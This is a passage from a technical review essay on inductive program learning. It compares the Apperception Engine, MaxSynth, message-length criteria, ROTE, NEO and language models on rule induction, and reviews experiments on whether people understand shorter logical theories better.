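| 30% | 20 |
| 40% | 40 |

The strict engine can rule out the simpler theories by the third reading. With 100 readings, 30 per cent of them mislabelled, the alternating theory scores about 35 and the always-on theory about 51. Lower is better, so the correct alternating theory is still preferred. A real search compares many more than two theories, and some will fit the errors by chance, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

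This experiment compares two rules for accepting a theory. It doesn't isolate the effect of shortness, because the tolerant version trades length against fit, and the results include no theory sizes. The sequences also favour the strict version on clean data, since they were chosen partly because the engine could solve them. The figures of 10 and 30 may be quite different for sequences that need larger theories. Still, a user who expects even a few wrong readings has good reason to accept needing a longer record.

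### Rule learners that add up literals and errors

Researchers in inductive logic programming, which builds programs that learn logical rules, have studied the same problem with larger data sets. Their systems usually learn a relation from separate examples, which the user labels as positive if the rules should derive them and negative if they should not. The order of the examples doesn't matter, so the results apply to sequences only indirectly.

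*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* describes how these systems overfit. If someone mislabels a negative example as positive, a learner that must fit every example adds a rule just to cover that one. At the extreme, a program can have a separate rule for each positive example, so that it fits the training data perfectly but is useless for predicting new examples.

Céline Hocquette and colleagues presented a system called MaxSynth in 2024 that avoids this by minimising

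literals in the program + false positives + false negatives

A literal is an atom or its negation, a false positive is a negative example that the rules derive, and a false negative is a positive example that they miss. The total of literals and errors makes the same kind of trade-off as the engine's tolerant cost with β at 1. An extra rule with three literals has to correct more than three errors to lower the total. The total also limits the search, because once the system has a program with a total of 12, no program with more than 12 literals can have a lower one.

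Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, replace this count with the length in bits of a message that states the rules and then the examples. They work through a small case about the numbers 0 to 9. The positive examples are 2 and 5, the negative example is 3, and the candidate rule accepts a number if it is prime. The message has these parts:

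| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The condition "prime" | 2.0 |
| How reliable the rule is | 6.5 |
| How many of the examples the rule accepts | 3.6 |
| Which numbers the examples are | 2.0 |
| The labels of the examples | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

Only 2 of the 17.5 bits describe the rule as a person would write it. A condition takes fewer bits when it occurs in more of the background facts. Four of the 16 background facts that the paper counts are about primes, and a share of one in four takes 2 bits. (The paper lists only 14 facts, which would give 1.8 bits.) In MaxSynth's count, by contrast, every literal adds 1, however general it is.

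Under MaxSynth's count, the prime rule has two literals and one false positive, for a total of 3. An empty program accepts nothing, so it misses both positive examples, for a total of 2, and MaxSynth chooses it. As with the engine's tolerant version, three examples are too few to justify a rule.

### How the code changes the winner

The part of the message that specifies the example numbers matters a lot when all the examples are positive. Suppose a learner sees only primes, all labelled positive, and compares a broad rule that accepts every number from 0 to 9 with a prime rule that accepts only the four primes in that range. Neither rule makes an error on the examples. MaxSynth's count is 1 for the broad rule and 2 for the prime rule, so MaxSynth selects the broad rule no matter how many primes the learner sees.

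In the message, the sender has to pick out the examples from all the numbers that the rule accepts. There are 120 ways to choose three numbers from ten, which takes 6.9 bits, but only four ways to choose three from the four primes, which takes 2 bits. With the 2 bits for the condition "prime" added, the comparison develops like this:

| Positive examples seen | Accept every number, in bits | Accept primes, in bits |
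|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 2, 3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

The remaining parts of the message are equally long for both rules. From the second example on, the prime rule gives the shorter total message, even though the rule itself is longer. This result assumes that the examples are a random sample of what the true rule accepts. If someone picked 2, 3 and 5 because they are small, the code would lead to too strong a conclusion.

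A sequence raises the same difficulty because it doesn't show what couldn't have happened, so the engine's users have to supply the constraint that a light can't be on and off at once. Under a code like the one above, a theory that predicts both at every reading would instead need 1 bit per reading to state which occurred. If each atom counts as one bit, for illustration, the alternating theory, with 5 atoms against 2, would have the shorter message from the fourth reading on.

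### What the longer code gained

Sharma and colleagues tested both costs on four families of tasks. One uses real, noisy data about drug molecules for Alzheimer's disease. The others are Zendo, a game of guessing a hidden rule; a synthetic problem about which trains travel east; and one-dimensional versions of the ARC puzzles, in which a solver works out how one row of coloured cells turns into another. The ARC puzzles are the closest to symbolic sequences.

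For most of the experiments, they generated 10,000 random programs per task and let each cost choose its favourite from the same pool. This makes the comparison fair, because a better search can't explain any difference. It also means that neither cost necessarily got the best program available. These were the results, measured by an accuracy that gives positive and negative test cases equal weight:

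| Training examples | Gain in accuracy from message length |
|---|---|
| 30 standard tasks | No significant difference |
| The same tasks with 10 to 50% noise | No significant difference |
| A single example | 6.8 points |
| Positive examples only | 9.2 points |
| Negative examples only | 25.9 points |

The last two rows come from a second learner that searches for good combinations of rules and minimises an approximation of the message length. The gain is largest when the training data contain only negative examples, because an empty program then fits all of them and scores zero under MaxSynth's count, but misses every positive case in the test.

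In random samples of 1 to 500 examples from the standard tasks, message length did significantly better than the simpler count at all eight sizes tested. Sharma and colleagues suggest that most of the full data sets are balanced or large enough for the simpler count to do well. When they dropped the preference for general conditions, accuracy fell by 6.6 points with a single example but did not change significantly at any larger size. A good prior matters most when there is hardly any data, as is the case for the engine.

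The tie under noise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prior for the noisy tasks assumed about one error in 5,000. The experimenters had reassigned up to half of the labels at random, so up to a quarter of all labels were wrong. A prior that assumes so few errors penalizes each one too heavily, much as a β set too high does. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that the prior was too optimistic.

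Both cost functions trade length against errors, but the paper reports no program sizes, so we can't tell whether the more accurate programs were shorter. In the example with the primes, the better rule is the longer one. MaxSynth can prove that its program has the lowest cost because its cost function is a simple sum, which lets it discard many rules early. The second learner lacks this shortcut and returns the best program it has found when its 1,000-second limit runs out.

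### When language models write the programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, a system that predicts an agent's next action by writing programs that explain its past actions. A language model reads a record of the agent's actions and writes many candidate programs in Python. ROTE then weights the candidates by how well they reproduce those actions. It assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divides the remaining ε among the other actions, so one surprising action doesn't eliminate a program.

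ROTE first predicted the actions of agents that moved in a grid of ten by ten cells and followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block to a corner. It then predicted the actions of ten people who acted out the same scripts, and finally those of robots that language models controlled in a simulated household. With its best settings, ROTE predicted 52 per cent of the scripted agents' actions and 33 per cent of the people's actions over several steps, and 54 per cent of the household robots' next actions.

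Jha and colleagues found that shorter programs were associated with higher accuracy for all three kinds of agent, although the likelihood doesn't include program length. They take this as evidence that short programs generalise better, but the finding is a correlation and has several other possible explanations.

Shortness may not explain why ROTE's accuracy rose as the average length of its programs fell. The instructions to the language model ask for concise code, so length had already influenced the programs before ROTE weighted them. Jha and colleagues also varied the number of candidate programs and plotted average length against accuracy for each number. A larger pool gives the system more chances to find a program that fits, which could raise accuracy and lower average length at the same time, even if length has no effect of its own. The true scripts were also short, at least for the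 agents in the grid, so a long program was likely to be wrong about them. The household robots had no such script, so the same pattern there is somewhat better evidence. But length in characters also counts variable names and comments, which don't affect a program's predictions.

A better test would compare the predictions of shorter and longer programs that fit the same moves equally well. The engine's ablation does roughly this.

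ROTE can combine the predictions of its k most probable programs, but its accuracy hardly changed whether k was 1, 10 or 30. Because the programs make definite predictions, most candidates soon have very little weight. In this case, a user could read one program and lose almost no accuracy, even though a mixture has a much better theoretical guarantee than the single shortest theory.

Jha and colleagues also tested transfer, which the engine's ablation didn't test. They had ROTE infer programs for an agent in one grid, then used those programs unchanged to predict the same agent in a different grid. Accuracy dropped but stayed above the rival methods'. They didn't compare how well short and long programs transfer, so their study doesn't test Evans and colleagues' claim that shorter theories transfer better.

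### Small programs and fast programs for integer sequences

Integer sequences are closer to the engine's letter puzzles. Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban have built systems that search for programs generating the sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a large public collection. The systems select programs for small size and for speed, which can conflict.

The Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, are a simple case. A very short program can repeat this definition almost word for word, calling itself twice for each new number. But it repeats so much work that the 30th number takes about 2.7 million calls. A program that stores the last two numbers and updates them in a loop needs about 30 rounds. Levin's measure, which penalizes running time, favors the loop unless it is more than about 16 bits longer than the first program.

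Both programs generate the same numbers, so the choice between them doesn't directly affect predictive accuracy. Speed can still help a search find the right program, because a fast candidate can produce more terms within a time limit, giving the system more chances to catch an error.

The KoLMogorov Test is a compression benchmark that scores language models on the length of the programs they write. The model receives a sequence and has to write the shortest program it can that prints the sequence exactly. The benchmark does not hold out part of the sequence for the program to predict, so a high score would show that a model can find short programs, but not whether those programs continue the sequence correctly.

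### When the penalty on length is too strong

In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a system called the Neural Theorizer (NEO) to prefer short programs. NEO is given pairs of observations, such as an object's position on a grid before and after some hidden moves. It has to explain each pair with a program, a series of codes from a limited vocabulary. The codes have no meaning at first, and a neural network learns what each one does. A reader therefore has to work out what the codes mean by watching their effects.

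NEO runs a program one code at a time and measures after each step how far the result is from the second observation. It then chooses the length k that minimises

λ^k × error after k steps

When λ is 1.2, each extra step has to reduce the error by at least a sixth to be worth including. Length doesn't matter when λ is 1, and longer programs have an advantage when it is below 1.

In the grid experiments, the object can move up, down, left or right. NEO trained on displacements of one to three moves. Some displacements were missing from the training data, and so were all programs of four to eight moves. For the test, NEO inferred a program from one pair and applied it to an object in a different position. Baek and colleagues tried several values of λ with a vocabulary of 36 codes, far more than the four it needed:

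| λ | Single moves with a code of their own | Accuracy on new combinations | Accuracy on longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 95.6% | 74.8% |
| About 1 | 100% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| 1.2 | 21.3% | 16.0% | 16.9% |

(The 95.6 may be a misprint, because the paper gives a lower accuracy, 85.9 per cent, for the pairs from which NEO inferred these programs.)

The strong penalty led NEO to use single codes for compound moves such as "right and down", which shortened its programs but left it without the parts to build new ones. A rival system that always used a single code, and so had the shortest possible programs, did even worse. It transferred displacements from its training data with 98 per cent accuracy but got every new combination and every longer program wrong.

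Baek and colleagues present the penalty as an application of the minimum description length principle and define λ as greater than 1. Yet their main grid experiments set λ to 0.95, which slightly favors longer programs, or 1.00, which ignores length. In the arithmetic task, where NEO has to express one number as another repeatedly multiplied by 2, 3, 5 or 7, λ starts at 1.01 and falls to 0.99. Only some of the image-editing experiments keep it above 1 throughout. NEO's good results therefore can't be due to a strong preference for short programs, although a cap on the number of steps during training, four in the grid experiments, still prevents very long ones.

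On the arithmetic task, a wider search mattered much more than the weight on length. NEO got about 2 per cent of the longer problems right when it wrote one program for each pair. It got about 70 per cent right when it wrote 1,024, discarded those that didn't fit and chose the most frequent of the rest, rather than the shortest.

An incomplete count might explain the collapse at λ = 1.2. The formula counts each step of a program but not the vocabulary, just as the engine's complexity measure leaves out the type signature. In the hardest version of the grid task, the training data contain 11 different displacements. If NEO gives each its own code, every program has a length of 1. A full description length would also include the definitions of the codes, of which there would be 11 instead of four.

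That penalty might not be enough, though. If all 11 displacements are equally common, naming one takes about 3.5 bits, and spelling it out in single moves takes about 4.9 bits on average. Over the 100,000 training pairs, the difference adds up to roughly 145,000 bits. The seven additional definitions would have to take more than 20,000 bits each to outweigh that. The shortest description of the training data could therefore be the one with 11 separate codes, even though it can't express the 13 other displacements of up to three moves. Yang and colleagues' language models had the same problem with longer calculations.

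## Readable theories compared with predictors that cannot be read

The experiments so far compared readable theories with one another. Testing whether readability itself reduces accuracy requires comparing them with a predictor that has no readable form, such as a neural network, whose predictions depend on thousands or billions of numerical weights. In *Making sense of raw input*, Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to understand what a system has learned. People can train it first and try to interpret it afterwards, or restrict it from the start so that whatever it learns is readable. The Apperception Engine is restricted in this way, and the dispute is over how much accuracy, if any, it loses as a result.

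### Two arguments about the cost

Requiring a theory to be readable may reduce its predictive accuracy. If unrestricted predictors can imitate every readable theory, the best unrestricted predictor is at least as accurate as the best readable theory. It may be much more accurate, because a person may not be able to write down the process behind a sequence in a few rules.

A larger choice of predictors makes it only slightly harder for a learner that prefers short rules to pick the right one from limited data. Yang and colleagues prove that if a general language can express every rule of a specialised language in at most C times the length, then switching to the general language multiplies the length term in their error bound by at most C, however many extra rules the general language can express.

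The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth, at least for data whose variables already mean something to people. In her best-known example, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system whose makers keep its formula secret. Her reasoning builds on the observation that many different models often fit a data set about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are enough of these models, some are probably simple.

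There can be many such models. Suppose a light alternates between on and off, and a predictor looks up the last four readings in a table with an answer for each of the 16 possible combinations. Only two combinations ever occur, so the data don't determine the other 14 answers, and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tables fit perfectly. One of them is the readable rule that the next reading is the opposite of the last. Most of the others follow no simple rule, but they predict just as well while the light keeps alternating.

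Both arguments can be right. The inequality compares the best members of two sets, while Rudin's argument is about whether the available data can distinguish the best predictor from a simple one that is nearly as good. The disagreement is therefore about particular kinds of data. When many models predict almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable, but this isn't guaranteed. In the example, the set includes the readable rule because the light follows that rule.

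A restriction can also improve accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, only the models restricted to the current subproblem stayed accurate on longer calculations. On test cases like the training ones, these models needed fewer examples, but the unrestricted models matched their accuracy when given enough data. All of these models are neural networks, so the result doesn't directly concern readability. But it shows that the inequality can mislead, because a learner doesn't automatically find the best predictor available to it.

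### The engine and four rivals

Evans and colleagues compared the engine with four other predictors. One always predicts the same value, and another predicts that nothing will change from the previous step. The other two are a small feed-forward neural network, which takes the previous two time steps as input, and an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from step to step. As before, a task counts as correct only if every withheld value is right. The figures for the networks are averages over five runs.

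| Predictor | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Constant guess | 8.6% | 2.5% | 26.7% |
| No-change guess | 29.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Feed-forward network | 15.5% | 1.3% | 17.9% |
| LSTM | 3.3% | 0.0% | 18.7% |

Chance can't explain the engine's lead. Evans and colleagues report a McNemar test for each difference, and all of them are significant. (Their formula uses all the errors each system made, whereas the standard test uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two got wrong. The standard version would give values at least as high.)

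But the networks also do worse than the no-change guess on both the automata and the letters. On the letters, they barely beat the one-in-six rate that Evans and colleagues give for random guessing. Networks that do worse than a rule with no learning have learned very little, so their scores are weak evidence about what unreadable predictors can do on such sequences.

### What each side had to work with

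Each network was trained only on the one short sequence it had to continue. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this explains the weak results, but call it "the only fair comparison" because the engine also gets only one sequence. To keep the comparison fair, they also didn't use a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to each cell and its neighbours. They say this would have helped a great deal on the automata, but it would have built in information about which cells are neighbours, which the engine isn't given.

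This gives the engine and the networks the same observations but leaves a large difference in prior knowledge. The engine starts with its rule language, the unity conditions and a series of templates for each domain. It is also given the order of the alphabet in the letter tasks, and the order of the notes and loudness levels in the music tasks. The networks have none of this and treat the letters as unrelated labels.

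A record of 14 letters gives the feed-forward network 12 training examples, each consisting of two letters and the one that follows. The training procedure sets aside about a tenth of these to determine when to stop. With six possible letters and two hidden layers of 20 units, the network has about 800 weights to fit to the remaining examples.

This network can't learn some of the sequences, however long it trains. In Hofstadter's theme song, the pair b, b is followed by b three times and then by c, d and e, so the last two letters don't determine the next one. The sequence a, b, c, d, e continues with a letter that hasn't occurred yet, and a network with no information about alphabetical order has no basis for predicting it. The engine can look up the next letter in the order its designers supplied.

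Evans and colleagues also considered a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model, but didn't test it. They were confident it would do badly because it needs a separate state for every combination of facts. That is a good reason for the automata, where eleven cells have 2,048 combinations, but it is less convincing for the letter sequences. At least six of the thirty repeat a short cycle, such as c, b, a, b, which a model with four hidden states can reproduce.

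The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that, on a single short sequence, a symbolic learner with suitable prior knowledge does far better than a neural network trained from scratch.

### The "human-level" claim

Both papers on the engine claim human-level performance on the letter sequences. The evidence is a footnote citing Meredith's *Seek-Whence: A Model of Pattern Perception* (1986) for the results of 25 students on twelve of Hofstadter's problems, the "Blackburn dozen", but the footnote gives no scores.

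The students and the engine can't have worked on the same set. The engine's thirty sequences include items from the C-test, which didn't exist until years after the students' test, and Hofstadter's original puzzles used numbers, not letters. Even with a human average for the same thirty items, the comparison would be quite uncertain, because a 95 per cent interval for the engine's score runs from about 59 to 88 per cent. The claim may be true, but nobody has tested people and the engine on the same items.

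*My Thoughts on the Apperception Engine*, a LessWrong forum post, calls the claim "very flashy" and makes two main criticisms. The first is that the engine searches by brute force, like early chess programs, and has no equivalent of the step-by-step improvement used to train neural networks. The post gives this as a reason to doubt that human-level results in a small domain would carry over to models of real-world systems. The second is that the engine doesn't reason with probabilities, so it suits discrete puzzles better than noisy data. One commenter agreed that the problems were very small and that the search didn't scale well. No reply from Evans and colleagues appears under the post.

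The criticism of the search is broadly right, since the engine uses a lot of memory on the short letter sequences, although the solver doesn't test theories one by one. The criticism about probabilities is only partly right, because the noise-tolerant version derives its objective function from Bayes' rule, though it still returns a single theory with definite predictions. Neither criticism covers the missing human comparison, which is the main weakness of the claim.

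### Language models since 2025

Evans and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their tasks were simple for people but hard for the best machine-learning systems, and that such systems needed thousands of examples before they could predict letter sequences. This no longer holds for all neural networks, because a language model trained on an enormous amount of text can attempt a new sequence using only the examples in its prompt.

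*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) provides the best comparison with people. The learner sees sets of labelled objects and must infer the logical rule behind the labels and apply it to new objects. Some models succeeded about as often as people. The study compared their accuracy on each rule in the last quarter of the task. GPT-2, an early model, could take in only 14 sets, so the study compared it with people's results on 14 sets. The models worked from text descriptions of the objects, and the paper warns that the choice of description may have affected their scores.

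Models did worse in *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), which used an artificial language with two kinds of marker, a and b, and two kinds of content word, A and B. A correct sentence has the form aA bB or bB aA. People quickly learned the order but had trouble learning which markers go with which words. GPT-4o and o3-mini never accepted an incorrect sentence, but a system that rejected every sentence would do the same. GPT-4o recognised only about 60 per cent of the correct sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so these results may not hold for their successors.

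None of these studies used the thirty sequences of letters. Evans and colleagues published them with their code, so a current model's training data may include them. A fair test would therefore need new sequences of the same kind.

The comparisons differ in how much the two sides had in common:

| Comparison | The same for both | Different |
|---|---|---|
| The engine and neural networks | Sequences and scoring | Prior knowledge |
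| The engine and Meredith's students | Some of the puzzles at most | The C-test items |
| Language models and people on logical rules | Rules and measure of accuracy | Form of the examples, earlier training |
| Yang and colleagues' restricted and unrestricted models | Calculations and answers | How much of the work is visible |

Only the last comparison tests methods under the same conditions, and it doesn't involve a readable theory. Resolving the dispute over readability requires a test in which a current language model and a symbolic learner continue the same new sequences, with background information as similar as possible.

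### Correct predictions without the correct rule

A correct prediction doesn't show that a language model has found the rule, even though the model can state a rule in words. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses machines with three internal states that read one letter at a time and output 1 or 0 after each. One sample prompt begins a1, b1, a1, b1, b1, c0, a1, c1, and the model has to predict the output after the 30th letter.

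All 29 outputs in that prompt fit a short rule, which gives 0 when c comes directly after b and 1 otherwise. The 30th letter is b, so the answer is 1. However, 26 of the 29 outputs are 1, so a predictor that always outputs 1 would also get the 30th right without having found the rule.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games whose rules the player has to work out, and measures separately how well players state the rules and how efficiently they complete the tasks. Models that stated the rules better also tended to complete the tasks more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 48 combinations of model and task. For people the correlation was 0.85, so a model's statement of a rule is a less reliable guide to its performance than a person's. According to the paper, a model may succeed by retrieving examples it has already seen, without inducing the rule.

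Models can also settle on a rule too quickly. In one task in *CogGym* (2026), people see a few numbers from an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. After 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all said yes in each of ten runs, reasoning that all the numbers are odd. People also considered that the numbers were all in the teens and thirties, so their answers were closer to those of a mixture of theories. *CogGym* chose this item for the strong disagreement between models and people, so it isn't typical. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since three numbers aren't enough to determine what the program does.

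If a model writes its rule as a program and the program makes the predictions, as in ROTE, a reader at least knows that the written rule is the one in use. Any gap in accuracy between the program and the model's direct answers would then measure how much accuracy that model loses by using a readable rule.

### Sequences without noise

A readable theory can be as accurate as any unreadable predictor when the sequence has no noise and follows a short rule in the available language, because the true rule predicts every symbol correctly. However, a search may fail to find that rule, or the record may be too short to identify it.

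An unreadable predictor may be less accurate than a readable rule. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tests a model on comparing three-digit numbers after 8,192 examples. The model was 97 per cent accurate when one number was half the other, but only 68 per cent accurate when they differed by a fifteenth. Its accuracy fell in the same way, from 93 to 62 per cent, when judging whether the sum of two numbers was greater than a third number. The paper compares this with people's approximate sense of number, which is also less reliable for close numbers. The rule children learn at school, to compare the digits from the left, gets every comparison right and fits on one line.

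### Sequences with noise

Random errors limit all predictors equally. If one reading in ten is wrong at random, no predictor can get more than 90 per cent of the recorded readings right on average, and the true rule achieves that. So with a long enough record, a readable theory need not lose accuracy here either.

Noise also makes it harder to tell predictors apart. On 100 test readings, a predictor with a true accuracy of 90 per cent will usually score between 84 and 96, so a simpler theory that is two points worse may score just as well. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argued in 2023 that noisier data sets lead to a larger share of models with nearly equal accuracy, which would make it more likely that one of them is simple.

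The hard part is finding the right theory. Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues describe neural networks as robust to noise but in need of a lot of data, and logic-based learners as needing little data but being sensitive to noise. A learner that is allowed to dismiss some examples as errors can also dismiss the ones that would have refuted a wrong rule. *Patterns Over Principles* (2025) asks language models to write a rule as a Python function and warns them that some examples may be wrong. In one type of failure, a model proposed ordinary addition plus a constant when the correct rule was addition in base 7 or base 9.

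The mistake is understandable, because adding 1 to the ordinary sum gives the right answer whenever the units column carries and no other column does. In base 9, for example, 5 + 6 is written 12 and 15 + 16 is written 32. A model can treat the remaining examples as noise. The model made a less understandable mistake when it had to work out the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet so that a becomes z and b becomes y. It tried to explain the cipher as a shift by a fixed number of places, but any such shift agrees with Atbash on at most two of the 26 letters.

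People also dismiss some evidence, depending on the order in which they see it. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models a task in which people saw the numbers 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31 and 39. They settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. When the 31 came second, they took it into account. A criterion that adds a rule's length to a fixed penalty for each exception would give the same total in either order. People who had to memorise other numbers at the same time held on to their first rule more strongly, and the paper reproduces this by having its program keep 20 candidate rules instead of 70.

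### Rules that are long or outside the language

Some short rules can't be written in a particular language. The Kolakoski sequence consists of 1s and 2s and begins 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2. The lengths of its runs of equal numbers are 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 and so on, which reproduces the sequence. *Learning to Learn a Language* explains that the sequence never settles into a repeating cycle and that each new term can be worked out from an earlier one. Every theory in the Apperception Engine's language makes predictions that eventually repeat in a cycle, so any such theory must eventually predict this sequence wrongly. This failure comes from the choice of language, since a readable general-purpose program of a few lines can generate the sequence.

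An unreadable predictor may have just as much trouble with such rules. In the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, each term depends on whether the binary form of its position contains an even or odd number of 11s. The rule is simple, but the terms are uncorrelated at every distance, so a predictor that relies on pairwise correlations gains nothing. On the binary digits of π, the model in *Learning to Learn a Language* did no better than a coin flip, and its loss stayed at one bit per digit throughout. A short program can compute those digits exactly, but the digits seen so far give no clue to what that program is.

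A readable theory must lose accuracy when the true rule is long and has no shorter approximation that is nearly as good. Suppose ten switches change at random at every step, and a table of 1,024 entries, filled in by coin flips, determines whether a light is on. A predictor with enough memory and data can learn the whole table and always be right. A theory that predicts "on" by default and lists 50 exceptions is right about 55 per cent of the time. Each further exception adds about a tenth of a percentage point. A theory that is always right needs about 512 exceptions, and hardly anyone could keep them all in mind, even though each line is readable.

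## Whether people understand shorter theories better

A list of 512 exceptions is hard to use, even if each line is readable. The Apperception Engine chooses between theories much closer in length. For example, it selects a theory of 12 atoms over one of 16. Evans and colleagues defend this preference partly by arguing that shorter theories are easier for people to read. Only experiments with readers can show whether such small differences affect how easily people read a theory.

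### Testing readers

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, measured readability in the way that schools test reading comprehension. A participant studies a program and then answers questions about what follows from it. Their introductory example has three rules and two facts:

- p holds between X and Y if p1 holds between X and some Z, and also between Z and Y.
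- p1 holds between X and Y if X is Y's father.
- p1 holds between X and Y if X is Y's mother.
- John is Mary's father, and Mary is Harry's mother.

The question is whether p holds between John and Harry. It does, because Mary links them, and a reader who notices that p means "grandparent" can answer almost immediately.

Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. They also measure how long people study the program, whether they can give its relation the right everyday name, and how long naming it takes. In their first experiment, though, the program appeared again beside the first question, so it tested how well people follow a program more than how well they remember one.

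Asking people which explanation they prefer measures how plausible they find it rather than how well they understand it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

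### Four family relations

The first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues involved 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. All had taken at least one course in Prolog, the language of the programs. Each student read four programs that defined the family-tree relations "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", each under the name p. For each program, the students answered seven questions and suggested a name for p. Five questions asked whether p held between two particular people, and two asked for which people it held.

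Some students read programs that used the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names, while others read programs that used q1, q2 and two-letter codes instead. Each student read two programs with a helper relation, p1, which means "parent", and two without it.

The helper can make a program much shorter. A definition of "great-grandparent" without it has to list all eight ways of combining fathers and mothers over three generations. If two rules define "parent" as the helper, one more rule covers all eight. The helper makes the program for "grandfather" slightly longer. The table gives each program's length by the engine's formula. The average scores combine the averages that Muggleton and colleagues report for students who named the relation correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

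| Relation | Atoms without helper | Atoms with helper | Average score out of 7 | Correct names, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6 | 7 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 | 5.9 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 10 | 9 | 4.2 | 32 |

Program length predicts these scores poorly. Students did best on "great-grandparent", which has by far the longest program when the helper is missing, and worst on "ancestor", which is short in both versions. The definition of "ancestor" refers to itself (a parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor), so a reader has to apply the rule repeatedly until the chain ends. All the students read the programs in the same order, with "ancestor" last, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison.

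The two versions of "great-grandparent" give a cleaner test of length, because they define the same relation with programs of 32 and 8 atoms. Muggleton and colleagues report only a marginal effect, and only among students who saw codes instead of family words and named the relation after answering the questions. In that group, students with the shorter program scored 1.6 points higher (p = 0.09). The 78 students were spread over eight combinations of conditions, so only about ten in that group read each version, and most students were already close to the maximum score. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

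Scores were more clearly related to whether students named the relation correctly. Students who named "ancestor" correctly averaged 5.8 out of 7, and those who named it wrongly averaged 3.1. Guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would give 2.5 correct answers on average. The gap between the two groups' scores was 1.0 to 1.5 points for the other three relations. This doesn't prove that finding the name helps, because a student who understands a program will find it easier both to name and to apply. However, in a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote down names for the relations before answering, without being told to. Muggleton and colleagues infer that they did this because it made the questions easier.

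(The low number of correct names for "grandfather" may have another cause. As printed, the version with the helper defines a parent of someone's father, which includes one grandmother and leaves out one grandfather. If students saw that version, "grandfather" was the wrong name for it.)

In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented chemistry. A system called Metagol learned a rule from positive and negative examples. People couldn't learn the relation from examples alone, but could apply the rule correctly when they were able to read it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this as the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie set in 1988. A system meets it if its explanation lets people perform better than they could by studying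 the data themselves. The experiment is good evidence for giving people a readable rule, but it doesn't compare a short rule with a long one.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

A correct explanation can also make people perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) measures an explanation's effect as the accuracy of people who receive it minus the accuracy of people who practise without it. The study used the Island Game, a version of noughts and crosses disguised to make it harder for participants to rely on what they know about the original game. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource.

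A program called MIPlain learned how to win from different positions. Its strategies use the idea of a pair, which in noughts and crosses means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In words, they are:

- To win in one move, make the move that wins.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

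The second strategy works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and first asked them to choose moves in 15 positions. Participants then trained on nine positions, picking one of two moves in each and learning which was correct. One group also received MIPlain's reasons, in words and pictures. Finally, both groups chose moves in 15 rotated or reflected versions of the first positions. The analysis covered the 58 participants whose initial scores were near the average, 29 in each group.

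The explanations made no significant difference for wins in one move. For wins in two moves, people with explanations did better than people without them (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, people with explanations did worse (p = 0.005), although both groups had started at the same level.

Ai and colleagues account for this with two conditions, which they call a cognitive window. The first concerns learning. An explanation does harm if it belongs to a set of possible programs that is too large for people to search. For programs of n rules, they calculate the size of the set as

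mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

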